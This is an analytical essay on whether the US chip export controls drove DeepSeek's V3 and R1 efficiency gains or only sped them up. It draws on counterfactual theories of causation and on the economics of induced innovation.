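# Do Bottlenecks Drive AI Innovation or Only Speed It Up?

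## DeepSeek, the chip restrictions and the dispute they started

DeepSeek is a Chinese artificial intelligence company that grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer. In December 2024 and January 2025 it released two language models, V3 and R1, that nearly matched the leading American systems, and it said V3's final training run cost under $6 million. By then the United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China for more than two years. Many observers concluded that the shortage had forced DeepSeek to invent cheaper methods. Others replied that such savings were coming across the industry anyway and that DeepSeek was only the first to show them.

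The dispute over DeepSeek raises a general question about how bottlenecks affect innovation. A bottleneck is the input whose shortage limits output most; in AI it is usually computing power, memory or the speed of the links between chips. A shortage might cause an invention that would not otherwise have appeared, bring forward one that was already coming, turn researchers towards different problems, or just slow them down.

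### Compute and algorithmic efficiency

A language model is a large set of numbers, called parameters, that turn text into a prediction of what comes next. The text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In training, the developer feeds the model trillions of tokens and keeps adjusting the parameters to improve the predictions. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per token for every parameter in use. V3 uses 37 billion parameters on each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. This computing power is called compute, and engineers measure it in operations (FLOP) or in chips and the hours they run.

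No single chip could train a large model in a useful time. Thousands of graphics processors (GPUs) share the work and exchange intermediate results, so the developer pays for the chips, the network between them, electricity and cooling. Running the finished model, called inference, takes far less computation per request, but the developer pays for every request. Laboratories also use compute for experiments that test which methods are worth a full training run.

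More compute generally produces a better model, but each improvement costs much more than the last. Dario Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), illustrated this with invented round numbers: a $1 million model might solve 20% of a set of coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. A better method lowers the cost of reaching each level. If it makes each dollar of compute twice as effective, the 40% model costs $5 million.

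Algorithmic efficiency is the name for how much capability a method yields per unit of compute. Multiplying it by physical compute gives effective compute:

E = A × C

Suppose a small laboratory has enough compute for 10^24 operations and a large one has enough for 10^25, and both start with the same method, with A = 1. The small laboratory then finds a method that needs only a quarter of the compute for the same result. Its A rises to 4 and its effective compute to 4 × 10^24, still well short of the large laboratory's 10^25. If the large laboratory copies the method, its effective compute rises to 4 × 10^25, which restores the tenfold gap. The formula is a simplification, since a method may help more at one scale or on one kind of task than on another.

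### The chips and the export rules

The fund High-Flyer bought about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips in 2021, before any export restrictions, according to *DeepSeek Debates*, an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025). High-Flyer already used AI in its trading. In May 2023 it spun off DeepSeek, which it financed itself. The two still share chips and staff.

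The engineers were saving money on hardware well before the US export controls. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024) describes how they built the 2021 cluster from a cheaper version of the A100 that plugs into ordinary servers, instead of using Nvidia's DGX machines. Each server delivered about 83% of the DGX's speed on the core arithmetic for about 60% of the price. The network needed 122 switches instead of the DGX design's 1,320, and the engineers estimated that the whole system cost about half as much. In exchange, they had to write more of their own software to move data between chips. Export controls cannot explain that choice, but the wish to spend less can, and a tight budget is also a kind of scarcity.

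The first broad controls came on 7 October 2022. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a rule from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, required a licence to export a chip to China if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more and had processing power equivalent to at least 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second. The Bureau applied a presumption of denial to most applications. The rule covered the A100 and its successor, the H100.

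Because the restrictions covered only chips that met both conditions, Nvidia could comply by slowing the links without changing the processor. It did so first with the A800 and then, in March 2023, with the H800. *Nvidia tweaks flagship H100 chip for export to China as H800* (Nellis and Lee, 2023) cites a chip industry source in China who said the H800 moved data to neighbouring chips at about half the H100's rate. Patel and colleagues noted that its raw computing power was the same. The H800's one weakness was therefore slow communication between chips. This matters a good deal when thousands of chips train one model, and much of V3's engineering went into working around it.

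The US government closed the gap a few months later with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), published on 25 October and effective from 17 November. The rule dropped link speed from the test and added a limit on "performance density", according to the National Law Review. Officials said the change would cover the A800 and H800, Export Compliance Daily reported. Chips already in China stayed there. Nvidia then designed a third chip, the H20, which was less suited to training and which it could still sell to China in January 2025. Further restrictions followed from 2024, up to a November 2026 rule on remote access to advanced chips.

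In July 2024, months before DeepSeek became famous, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in an interview translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* that money had never been the obstacle and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Two months earlier, DeepSeek had released V2, a model it offered at about one-seventieth of the price of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. The release set off a price war among Chinese developers, but few people outside the industry noticed.

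### V3, R1 and the $5.6 million

V3 followed in December 2024. It is a mixture of experts, a design in which each token uses only a small share of the network's parameters, in this case 37 billion of 671 billion. DeepSeek released the trained parameters for anyone to download. In the company's own tests, the model performed on par with GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a range of standard benchmarks. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) breaks the cost down as follows.

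| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Final tuning | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The GPU hours are DeepSeek's own count for the run, which used a cluster of 2,048 H800s and completed its main stage in under two months. The dollar figure depends on an assumed rental price. At $3 an hour, the same run would have cost $8.4 million. DeepSeek also stated that the total covers only the official training run and excludes earlier research and trial experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. The total also excludes hardware purchases and staff salaries. Patel and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had spent well over $500 million on chips, and reported that one of V3's main components took a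 team several months to develop.

The reported figure is narrow in scope, but within that scope it looks sound. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied standard formulas to V3's published dimensions and arrived at 2.9 × 10^24 operations, or about 2.5 million GPU hours, within roughly a tenth of what DeepSeek reported. This suggests that DeepSeek made good use of the known relation between compute and model size.

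How well DeepSeek did depends on the comparison. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compared V3 with Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta that performed about as well as V3 or worse. Training Llama took 30.84 million GPU hours, eleven times as many as V3, even though it used a better chip, the H100. But Llama uses all of its 405 billion parameters on every token, which is also eleven times as many as V3 uses, so most of the gap in hours comes from V3's mixture-of-experts design. Many press comparisons were looser and set the cost of the V3 training run alone against the entire AI budgets of American companies.

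In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. DeepSeek built it by applying reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, to V3's base model. A first version, R1-Zero, reasoned well but wrote poorly and mixed languages. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the team fixed this with a few thousand example dialogues and further rounds of tuning. On reasoning tests, R1 roughly matched o1, which OpenAI had announced only in September 2024. The $5.6 million does not cover R1, and DeepSeek's paper at the time gave no figure for R1's compute.

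R1 was the model that drew public attention. On Monday 27 January 2025, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, erasing close to $600 billion of market value, the largest one-day loss for any US company (NBC DFW, *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap*). Fortune (2025) reported steep falls at other chip companies, including Broadcom and TSMC. Investors appear to have reasoned that the world would buy fewer chips if good models needed so few.

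### Two readings of the same models

Two days after the fall, the Washington think tank Brookings published *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), a commentary that makes a forceful case that scarcity drives innovation. It argues that American companies have treated more computing power as always better and have spent accordingly, and that this abundance leaves them with "less pressure to use those resources efficiently". Chinese engineers could not get as many of the best chips, so they worked on training methods that needed fewer. On this view, the controls may have sped up the progress they were meant to slow, and once China makes its own advanced chips, it will have both the hardware and the better methods.

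This argument makes two claims, one about the effect of scarcity in China and one about the effect of abundance in America, and there is less evidence for the second. DeepSeek's public account shows that it made savings, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic publish little about how they train their models, so they may have made the same savings. The article acknowledges that it relies on DeepSeek's cost claims, and Brookings discloses that Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft are among its donors.

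Broader evidence better fits the claim that the shortage changed the direction of research. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, found that after the 2022 controls China's relative research emphasis moved towards compression, more efficient inference and other ways of using less compute. This is a correlation, however, and over the same years the Chinese government was promoting open models that firms could run on their own machines.

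Amodei takes the opposite view, that the export controls "were not the main factor" behind DeepSeek's innovations. He praises the engineering but argues that DeepSeek was not much shorter of resources than its American rivals. In his account, laboratories find savings all the time, some small and some large, and the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls every year. By his calculation, V3 was no cheaper than that trend predicted. He calls it "an expected point on an ongoing cost reduction curve" and says the novelty was that a Chinese company got there first.

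Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, a DeepSeek competitor, and wrote the essay to defend export controls. That defence would be harder to make if the controls had produced the savings. Part of his argument also relies on Anthropic's own costs, which outsiders cannot check. But Amodei is not alone in seeing a trend. Patel and colleagues also thought it unsurprising that a model from late 2024 could match GPT-4o, released that May, with less compute. They granted that DeepSeek was the first to reach that combination of cost and capability.

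The two sides disagree about how scarce DeepSeek's chips were. Patel and colleagues believed it had access to around 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. Amodei treated the 50,000 figure as unconfirmed and guessed that it was within a factor of two or three of what the major American laboratories held. Brookings called suggestions of undisclosed computing power unsubstantiated. If the high estimate is right, DeepSeek had fewer chips than its rivals but still had many, and the 2,048 that trained V3 were a small part of what it could use for research.

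Liang's interview is usually quoted in support of the scarcity reading, but it contains evidence for both sides. Liang said that DeepSeek studied new model structures to get more capability out of limited resources. But in ChinaTalk's translation, Liang also estimated that the best Chinese developers needed about four times as much compute as the best foreign ones for the same result, with a factor of two from model structure and training and another two from data. If that was even roughly true in mid-2024, abundance had not made the leading American laboratories careless, and DeepSeek was still catching up with them in efficiency six months before V3. Neither the interview nor the cost table shows what the same engineers would have built with all the H100s they wanted, or how soon somebody else would have published the same savings.

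## What separates an essential cause from an accelerator

We can ask what DeepSeek's engineers would have built with all the H100s they wanted. This is a counterfactual question, meaning one about what would have happened if some condition had been different. Many philosophers define causes using such questions, and the best-known definition comes from the American philosopher David Lewis. In *Causation*, Lewis (1973) held that when two events c and e both happened, e causally depends on c if e would not have happened without c.

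To judge whether that is so, Lewis compared possible worlds, meaning complete ways that history might have gone. The claim "without c, no e" is true if some world with neither event is closer to the actual world than any world that has e but lacks c. The closest worlds normally share the actual past until just before the event. To test the chip controls of October 2022, one keeps history unchanged until just before the rule appeared, then removes the rule. In that world, High-Flyer still owns its 10,000 A100s, and its engineers still habitually save money on hardware. Lewis accepted that closeness is vague and that claims about causes are therefore vague too.

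His definition is also broad, since it counts anything the effect depends on as a cause. Lewis declined to explain how people pick out one of these as "the" cause. DeepSeek's savings surely depended on High-Flyer's money and on particular engineers. When Amodei wrote that the export controls were not the main factor, he was ranking causes, which leaves open that the controls were one of them.

In a dispute about timing, dates are more useful than a plain yes or no. Let D be the date an innovation appeared, D′ the date it would have appeared without the shortage, and T a chosen period, such as one year or three.

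- The shortage was an essential driver if D′ − D is longer than T, or if the innovation would never have appeared.
- It was an accelerator if D′ − D is more than zero but no longer than T.

Calling a shortage essential is a definite claim only if it specifies a period. If a shortage brought a method forward by eighteen months, it was essential to having the method within a year of when it appeared. Over three years it was only an accelerator, because the method would have arrived by then anyway.

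The same shortage may also redirect research and slow it down. A laboratory with too few chips might write communication software it would never otherwise have needed, find a more efficient model design a few months early, and put off large experiments.

Invention also involves luck, so D′ is rarely a single date. In his *Postscripts to "Causation"* (1986), Lewis allowed for chance by counting an effect as dependent on a cause if the effect would have been much less likely without it. "Much less" means smaller by a large factor, so a fall from 1% to 0.1% counts as much as a fall from 100% to 10%. Suppose that with the shortage, somebody had a 60% chance of finding a certain method within two years. The shortage was close to essential over that period if the chance without it was 2%, but helped only a little if the chance was 50%.

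### Whether bringing something forward counts as causing it

The shortage could have caused DeepSeek's savings even if they were coming anyway, although people often conclude otherwise. Lewis gave the example of Ned Kelly, the Australian outlaw, in *Causation as Influence* (2000). Kelly would have died sooner or later without the hanging, but the hanging still caused his death.

Bennett (1987) pointed out in *Event-causation* that people treat hastening and delaying differently. Suppose heavy rain falls in April, and electrical storms follow in May and June. The forest is too wet to burn in May, but lightning sets it alight in June. Without the rain it would have burned in May, yet hardly anyone would say that the April rain caused the June fire. But if lightning ignites a forest that would otherwise have burned a month later, everyone would call the lightning the cause. Bennett concluded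 that causing a fire means making something burn at a certain time "rather than later or never". By that standard, an accelerator is a cause in the full sense.

Bennett thought this asymmetry was fatal to Lewis's kind of definition. A misunderstanding that delays a couple's reconciliation is not a cause of it, so a counterfactual definition implies that the same reconciliation could have happened earlier without the misunderstanding. A marriage counsellor who hastens a reconciliation is a cause of it, so the definition implies that it would not have happened without the counsellor, and that the later one that would have taken place is a different event. Together, these judgements imply that an event could have happened earlier than it did but never later. This leads to a contradiction, because an early reconciliation in one possible world and a late one in another would be the same event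 if the late one is what actually happened, but different events if the early one is.

In 1998, the philosopher L. A. Paul proposed revising the account so that e depends on c if, without c, e would have happened later or not at all. This avoids having to decide whether a later fire would have been the same fire. Lewis adopted the idea in *Causation as Influence* and also counted delayers as causes. He noted that Bennett had by then given up the asymmetry. He also suggested that people hesitate to call delayers causes because a delayer often brings about the later event by preventing an earlier one, and "prevented" is then the word that comes to mind.

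Lewis referred here to Penelope Mackie's "Causing, Delaying, and Hastening: Do Rains Cause Fires?" (1992), which also traces the asymmetry to the different ways hastening and delaying relate to preventing. Mackie thought her explanation would work whether or not delayers are causes. She was inclined to think that they are, and that it is merely odd to call them causes.

The disagreement is mostly about whether delaying an event counts as causing it. DeepSeek's admirers and sceptics can both accept that hastening an event ordinarily does. Somebody who believes the shortage brought the savings forward by six months can truthfully say that it caused them. On Lewis's later view, even a shortage that delayed an invention by a year would be among its causes. Calling the shortage a cause therefore settles very little, and the useful question is how much time it gained or lost.

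### When another cause was waiting

Sometimes an effect does not depend on its cause, because a backup would have produced it anyway. Philosophers call this pre-emption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) gives the example of two assassins who aim at a dictator. The first fires and kills him, and the second, seeing the first pull the trigger, holds back. The first assassin caused the death, even though the second would have killed the dictator if the first had not fired.

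Lewis handled such cases by tracing a chain of events. By the time the bullet is in flight, the second assassin has already held back, so the death depends on the bullet. The bullet's flight in turn depends on the first assassin taking aim. No such chain leads from the second assassin to the death. Lewis therefore defined a cause as the first event in a chain where each event depends on the one before, even if the last event does not depend on the first.

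In DeepSeek's case, the wish to cut costs is an obvious candidate for the backup cause. The company's engineers were already economising before the export controls, and every request costs money to serve on any chip. Suppose the H800's slow links did lead the team to rewrite its software, but the wish to cut costs would have led it to much the same software within a few months. The controls would then be an actual cause of the software but not an essential driver of it. The roles could also be reversed, with cost-cutting as the actual cause and the controls as the backup.

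Engineers' statements about why they did something, or a design that fits the weak point of a particular chip, help establish the actual chain of causes, but they cannot show that there was no backup, meaning another cause that would have led to the same innovation. Showing that requires knowing what budgets, customers and competitors would have led people to do without the bottleneck. Simultaneous discovery, in which several teams reach the same idea independently, is therefore relevant to the dispute.

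Publishing a method makes it harder to tell whether another laboratory would have developed it anyway. *Causation as Influence* describes two children, Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters the bottle. Billy's flies through the place where the bottle was, though nothing interfered with it on the way. Similarly, once one laboratory publishes a good method, others can copy it and drop their own half-finished versions. A lack of finished rivals after publication is therefore weak evidence that none was coming. The work other laboratories already had under way before publication is better evidence of whether one was.

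### Three different worlds without the shortage

In this dispute, "without the shortage" can mean at least three scenarios with different consequences: no export controls, ample compute for DeepSeek alone, or ample compute for everyone.

If the United States had never imposed the controls, Nvidia would have had no reason to make the H800, and DeepSeek could have trained V3 on H100s with fast links. Liang's remark that chips, not money, were the obstacle suggests that DeepSeek would have bought many more, though it would still have had to pay for them and compete with other buyers. It would have had much less reason to write software specifically for slow links, but most of its reason to develop methods that lower the cost of each request would have remained.

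A different change would be to give DeepSeek alone as many H100s as a leading American laboratory. Other Chinese developers would still have been short of chips, and one of them might have found the same savings. In that case, DeepSeek's shortage would have been essential to its own invention of the method but not to the method's invention in China. DeepSeek would also still have had a reason to economize that was unrelated to its own shortage, because it was selling into the price war that its V2 model had started.

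If everyone had ample compute, no constrained rival would remain to make the discovery. Competition might still keep the search for savings going, because a laboratory that halved its costs could train a better model than competitors with the same chips. This world is much harder to reason about because it differs from the actual one in so many ways. In *Postscripts to "Causation"*, Lewis discussed the claim that an economic depression caused a wave of bankruptcies. Removing the whole depression changes history so much that it becomes unclear what to hold fixed, including whether firms founded because of the depression would exist. One can much more easily say that a particular firm would have survived without a particular event. Whether "compute scarcity" led to "efficient AI" is similarly unmanageable as a question, so it is better to ask something narrower, such as whether slow links led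 to a certain piece of communication software.

Historians have a similar test. *The (Im)possible Ways of History*, a master's thesis (Bakaiev, 2019), summarises the philosopher Julian Reiss's advice that a counterfactual should change as little as possible of what is known, and only in ways that the circumstances of the time made likely. A world without the October 2022 rule meets this standard fairly well, since the government could have waited, but a world with ample compute for everyone meets it poorly because it would need chip factories that nobody had built.

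People in this dispute often treat evidence about one of these worlds as evidence about another. Amodei's denial is about the export controls, while the Brookings argument that abundance weakens the pressure to be efficient is about how much compute a laboratory has, whatever the reason. Both could be right. DeepSeek might have designed V3 in much the same way without the controls, and might still have grown careless if it had had ten times the chips.

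Literally unlimited compute is no use as a comparison. Suppose that a job needs an amount of compute C at a price p, and that a new method cuts the need by a factor k. The method then saves

p × C × (1 − 1/k)

If compute is free and unlimited, p is zero, so the saving is zero for every k. Nobody would have a reason to look for methods that save compute, so scarcity would be essential to all of them. The same is true of every input that people have economised on, so we can't learn anything about DeepSeek from it.

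A laboratory with ample but finite compute can still have a strong reason to save it. Suppose a laboratory spends $100 million on compute, the price falls to a tenth, and it then uses ten times as much. It still spends $100 million, so a method that halves the compute it needs still saves $50 million. If it uses only five times as much, it spends $50 million and the method saves $25 million. The strength of a compute-rich laboratory's reason to save therefore depends on how fast its use grows, which is an empirical question. In a fair test of the scarcity thesis, DeepSeek would have the same chips as a leading American laboratory and would have to pay for them.

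### Which innovation, and by when

The answer also depends on what counts as the same innovation. Lewis warned in 1973 against confusing an event with a description of it. If Socrates had escaped from prison and a lion had eaten him, the phrase "the death of Socrates" would still have applied, but to a different event.

A language model stores intermediate results, called the KV cache, so that it can continue a text without reprocessing all of it. The cache takes up scarce memory, and DeepSeek's V2 introduced a method called multi-head latent attention, which compresses it. The table shows how the verdict on whether a shortage was an essential cause or an accelerator might change with the description and the period. The first two delays are invented. The third is zero because engineers already had ways of shrinking the cache before October 2022.

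| What counts as the innovation | Delay without the shortage | Verdict over one year | Verdict over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-head latent attention exactly | 5 years | Essential driver | Essential driver |
| Any method that shrinks the cache as much, with equally good results | 18 months | Essential driver | Accelerator |
| Any method that shrinks the cache | None | Neither | Neither |

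It is easy to show that a shortage was essential to an outcome if the outcome is described narrowly. Lewis called an event fragile if it could not have happened at another time or in another manner. In one of his examples, a man eats a big dinner and then some poisoned chocolates. The dinner slows the poison, slightly changing the time and manner of his death. If the death is fragile enough, the dinner is one of its causes, which is absurd in most contexts. By the same reasoning, V3, exactly as it was built, depended on the controls and also on who happened to be in the office. It is a mistake to show that the shortage was essential to one exact method and then write as if it had been essential to cheap AI.

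Historians face this problem whenever they call something inevitable. The philosopher Yemima Ben-Menahem, in *Historical contingency* (1997), treated contingency and necessity as matters of degree. The less sensitive an outcome is to initial conditions, the more necessary and less contingent it is. This definition has the advantage of separating necessity from causation. An invention can have clear causes and still be contingent if small changes would have prevented it. It can also be close to necessary without any single indispensable cause if many starting points lead to it. Those who say the savings were coming anyway are claiming necessity in this sense.

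It is useful to ask which conditions the outcome is sensitive to. *Historicity and Explanation* (2019) describes the philosopher John Beatty's distinction between two senses of contingency. An event is contingent upon an earlier one if it depends on it, and contingent per se if it might not have happened or might have gone differently. Multi-head latent attention could be contingent per se, because it took a clever idea that nobody was bound to have, but depend little on the chip supply. Showing that nobody else was about to invent it would therefore not be enough to show that the chip shortage was responsible.

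Northcott (2026), in *Historical Necessity*, also defined necessity by causal sensitivity. He concluded that it is always relative and belongs to historical explanations, not to history itself. Ben-Menahem argued in *If Counterfactuals Were Excluded from Historical Reasoning* (2016) that evidence can still confirm or disconfirm counterfactual claims, even though they are sensitive to the description they use. Once a historian specifies the method, the period and the alternative world, the claim about DeepSeek is as open to evidence as other historical claims. The description should suit the purpose. A history of DeepSeek's engineering needs the exact method, while judging whether the controls backfired depends on how much capability the savings gave per unit of compute, whatever the method.

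### How much time a lost technique would cost

For that purpose a simple calculation turns a saving into a length of time. Suppose that algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor g every year, and that one technique multiplies it by k. Take the technique away, and efficiency falls to 1/k of what it was. If everything else goes on improving at the same rate, efficiency is back at its old level after d years, where g^d = k. Taking logarithms gives

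d = ln k / ln g

If efficiency grows threefold a year, the delay for a technique that doubles efficiency is about 7.6 months. If it grows sixfold, the delay is about 4.6 months. Published estimates of yearly growth vary enough to make both rates worth considering.

| Gain from the technique (k) | Delay if g = 3 | Delay if g = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 0.17 years | 0.10 years |
| 2 times | 0.63 years | 0.39 years |
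| 4 times | 1.26 years | 0.77 years |
| 10 times | 2.10 years | 1.29 years |

Any single technique matters less when the field is moving faster. Without that technique, the field would need time to reach the same efficiency by other means, but this may take much less time than finding the technique itself. A shortage could therefore be essential to a technique that nobody else would ever have invented and still put the field only a few months ahead in efficiency.

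The formula assumes that other progress would have continued unchanged without the technique. The true delay would be shorter if the engineers who developed it had made similar gains on other work, or if another method had produced the same savings. If later methods build on the technique, its absence would also reduce yearly growth, and the delay would get longer over time.

A shortage may slow the yearly growth in efficiency, because a laboratory with fewer chips can run fewer experiments. Suppose a shortage leads a laboratory to a technique that doubles its efficiency at once but cuts its yearly growth from a factor of 3 to 2.5. After t years its efficiency is 2 × 2.5^t, against 3^t without the shortage. The laboratory is more efficient than it would have been without the shortage until t = ln 2 / ln 1.2, or about 3.8 years, and less efficient after that. If the technique had raised efficiency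 by only a fifth, the advantage would have lasted one year.

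## When economic theory expects scarcity to encourage invention

Whether a shortage leads a laboratory to look for more efficient techniques depends partly on what it would gain from them. Economists have studied this at least since 1932, when John Hicks argued in *The Theory of Wages* that a change in the relative prices of inputs is "itself a spur to invention", particularly of ways to save whatever has become expensive. Hicks wanted to explain why so many inventions saved labour. Capital had grown faster than labour in Europe over the previous few centuries, and he thought this had encouraged employers to look for ways to use fewer workers. Economists call Hicks's idea induced innovation, and the Brookings argument about DeepSeek is one version of it.

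Rosenberg (1969), in *The Direction of Technological Change*, described how economists had come to doubt that a scarce input encourages inventions that save it. W. E. G. Salter objected in 1960 that a firm wants to reduce its total costs, whichever input it saves. When wages rise, saving $1 million on machinery is still worth as much as saving $1 million on wages. On this view, Hicks had confused invention with substitution, in which firms switch to cheaper inputs using methods they already know. Some economists added that calling labour "dear" makes little sense in a competitive market, because firms hire each input up to the point where the last unit earns what it costs.

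Salter was right about two savings of equal value, but a rise in an input's price can change how much a firm saves by using less of it. Suppose a firm spends $50 million on labour and $50 million on machines, and a year of research could cut its use of either by a tenth. Each project would save $5 million. If wages double and the firm keeps all its workers, the labour project would save $10 million. But if the firm can easily replace workers with machines, it may keep only a quarter of them. Its wage bill would then fall to $25 million, and the labour project would save $2.5 million. A higher price therefore makes research into using less of an input more attractive only if the firm can't easily replace that input.

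Firms always want to cut costs, so this motive explains little about which inventions appear and when. Rosenberg argued instead that most firms start from the processes they already use and try to relieve the most restrictive constraint. In 1900, for example, Frederick Taylor and his associates exhibited a new tool steel that could cut hard metal at 80 to 100 feet a minute instead of about 20. Existing machine tools could not withstand the strain, so engineers had to redesign them.

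In that example, the bottleneck came from an improvement, not a shortage. A laboratory with the best chips also has some constraint that limits it most, and its engineers work on that constraint too. The H800's slow links may therefore have determined which problem DeepSeek's engineers worked on without making them any more inventive. Rosenberg cautioned, however, that historical examples prove nothing by themselves.

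The best-known historical argument of this kind is H. J. Habakkuk's, from 1962. He held that plentiful land drew nineteenth-century Americans into farming, so manufacturers had to pay high wages and had more reason than their British rivals to replace workers with machines. The economic historian Peter Temin disputed the assumptions behind this argument. Critics have also pointed out that American interest rates were high, which made machines expensive to finance. If both capital and labour were scarce, it is less clear which one manufacturers had more reason to save.

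### The price effect and the market-size effect

Acemoglu (2002), in *Directed Technical Change*, identified two forces that pull research in opposite directions. The price effect favours scarce inputs, because goods made with them sell for more. The market-size effect favours abundant inputs, because more people can use an invention that works with them.

Hanlon (2014), in *Necessity is the Mother of Invention*, used this model to study a shortage of American cotton in Britain in the 1860s. In Hanlon's version there are two raw materials, and each goes into its own product and needs its own kind of machine. An inventor pays a fixed cost to design a machine, patents the design and sells the machines at a monopoly price. The value of the design is

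V = β × p^(1/α) × Z / r

Here p is the price of the product, Z is the quantity of the raw material, r is the interest rate, and α and β are constants. A shortage of the raw material lowers Z, so the inventor sells fewer machines. But it also raises p, so each machine is worth more to its buyer.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace the other, determines which effect is larger. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and the scarce input's price rises only a little because buyers readily switch to the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarce input's price rises steeply.

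Suppose the supply of one input halves relative to the other. Before any new machines appear, the value of a design for the scarce input relative to one for the abundant input changes as follows.

| σ | Effect of the higher price | Effect of the smaller market | Combined effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | × 4 | × 0.5 | × 2 |
| 1 | × 2 | × 0.5 | × 1 |
| 2 | × 1.41 | × 0.5 | × 0.71 |

When σ is 0.5, inventors' incentive to work on the scarce input doubles. When σ is 2, that incentive falls by about 30%, and research moves towards the abundant input.

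For AI, the result depends on which two inputs are being compared. Inside a training run, arithmetic and communication are close complements, because a processor waiting for data from another chip can't make up for the delay by calculating faster. The model therefore implies that slow links should draw research towards communication. How easily researchers can replace compute is much less clear. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that they can probably do so more easily than estimates from other fields suggest.

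The model also leaves open how a shortage affects the total amount of useful research. It explains only the balance between two kinds of technology, and a shortage could tilt research towards saving chips while reducing that total.

### When scarcity leads to better technology overall

In *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?*, Acemoglu (2010) concludes that scarcity of labour encourages technology that lowers labour's marginal product (the extra output from one more worker) and discourages technology that raises it.

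For example, a self-service checkout does a cashier's job, so the more of these checkouts a shop has, the less an extra cashier adds. A shop that can't find cashiers gains a lot from such a machine. A faster till, by contrast, makes each cashier more productive, so an extra cashier adds more. A shop with few cashiers gains less from faster tills because fewer people will use them.

To put this mathematically, let G(L, θ) be the output from a quantity of labour L and a level of technology θ, with all other inputs fixed. Developers improve the technology until the gain from a little more of it, ∂G/∂θ, equals the cost. What matters is how this gain changes when labour becomes scarcer, which depends on the cross-derivative

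∂²G / ∂L∂θ

This derivative measures how technology changes the marginal product of labour. Because the order of differentiation doesn't matter, it also measures how labour changes the gain from technology. If the derivative is negative, each additional worker makes better technology less valuable, so a loss of workers makes the technology more valuable and developers invest more in it. If the derivative is positive, a loss of workers leads developers to invest less.

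Even where scarcity encourages technology, the response may be small. In one of Acemoglu's numerical examples, technology shifts tasks from workers to machines, and a minimum wage raises pay from 4 to 5. Employment falls by almost half, while the technology index rises only from 0.75 to 0.80. Acemoglu noted that total output in such cases may fall because fewer people work, but can rise if technology responds strongly enough.

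Most standard models of economic growth imply that scarcity discourages technology. In the Cobb–Douglas model, for example, better technology always raises the marginal product of labour. Models in which machines take over workers' tasks tend to imply that scarcity encourages technology. Both kinds of model may be right for different periods. Acemoglu suggested that the machines of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries may have replaced labour in this way, even if today's technology does not.

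Scarcity can bring about a real advance only if firms were investing too little in technology beforehand, a second condition that people who cite Hicks often overlook. If every firm chooses its own technology and receives all the benefits, each will already have chosen whatever gives the most output after costs. A labour shortage may lead firms to buy different machines, but those machines would have reduced net output before the shortage. Acemoglu applied this to Habakkuk's case, arguing that if American machines had been worthwhile in Britain, competitive British firms would have used them too.

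Firms may well invest too little in a technology when others share the benefits or when a monopolist supplies it. The first condition seems to hold in AI, since laboratories learn from each other's publications and DeepSeek released its models openly. A shortage could therefore push a laboratory into research that mostly benefits others.

It is harder to see how a shortage could benefit the laboratory that suffers it. With unrestricted access to chips, DeepSeek could still have chosen to train V3 on 2,048 of them. Acemoglu made a similar point about environmental rules, which some economists believe make firms more productive. A rule that applies to a single profit-maximising firm can't raise that firm's profits, though a rule for a whole industry can raise every firm's profits. The Brookings claim that abundance reduces the pressure to be efficient therefore holds only if well-supplied laboratories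 overlook profitable savings.

### Applying the condition to compute

A simple formula can illustrate how Acemoglu's condition might apply to compute. Assume that the value of a laboratory's models depends only on its effective compute, so that

V = f(AC)

where A is algorithmic efficiency and C is physical compute. One more unit of compute is then worth A × f′(AC). To see how better algorithms change this, differentiate with respect to A and write x for AC:

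f′(x) + x f″(x)

The first term is positive because a better algorithm gets more out of each additional chip. The second is usually negative because the better algorithm has already given the laboratory more effective compute, which makes any further effective compute worth less. If the sum is positive, better algorithms raise the marginal product of compute, so scarcity discourages the search for them. If the sum is negative, scarcity encourages the search.

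The sign of the sum depends on the shape of f. If f is a logarithm, the two terms cancel. If f = x^a, with a between 0 and 1, the sum is a²x^(a−1), which is positive. If f = −x^(−b), with b above 0, the sum is −b²x^(−b−1), which is negative. The next table shows what a method that doubles algorithmic efficiency would be worth to a small laboratory with 1 unit of compute and to a large one with 10. The units of value differ between rows, so values can be compared only within a row.

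| Shape of f | Gain for the small laboratory | Gain for the large laboratory | Effect of scarcity on the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| log₂ x | 1.00 | 1.00 | None |
| x^0.5 | 0.41 | 1.31 | Discourages |
| −1/x | 0.50 | 0.05 | Encourages |

Under the logarithmic assumption, every doubling of effective compute adds the same value. In Amodei's hypothetical figures for coding tasks, for example, each tenfold increase in spending solves another 20% of the tasks, so a method that doubles efficiency adds about 6 percentage points whether the laboratory is large or small.

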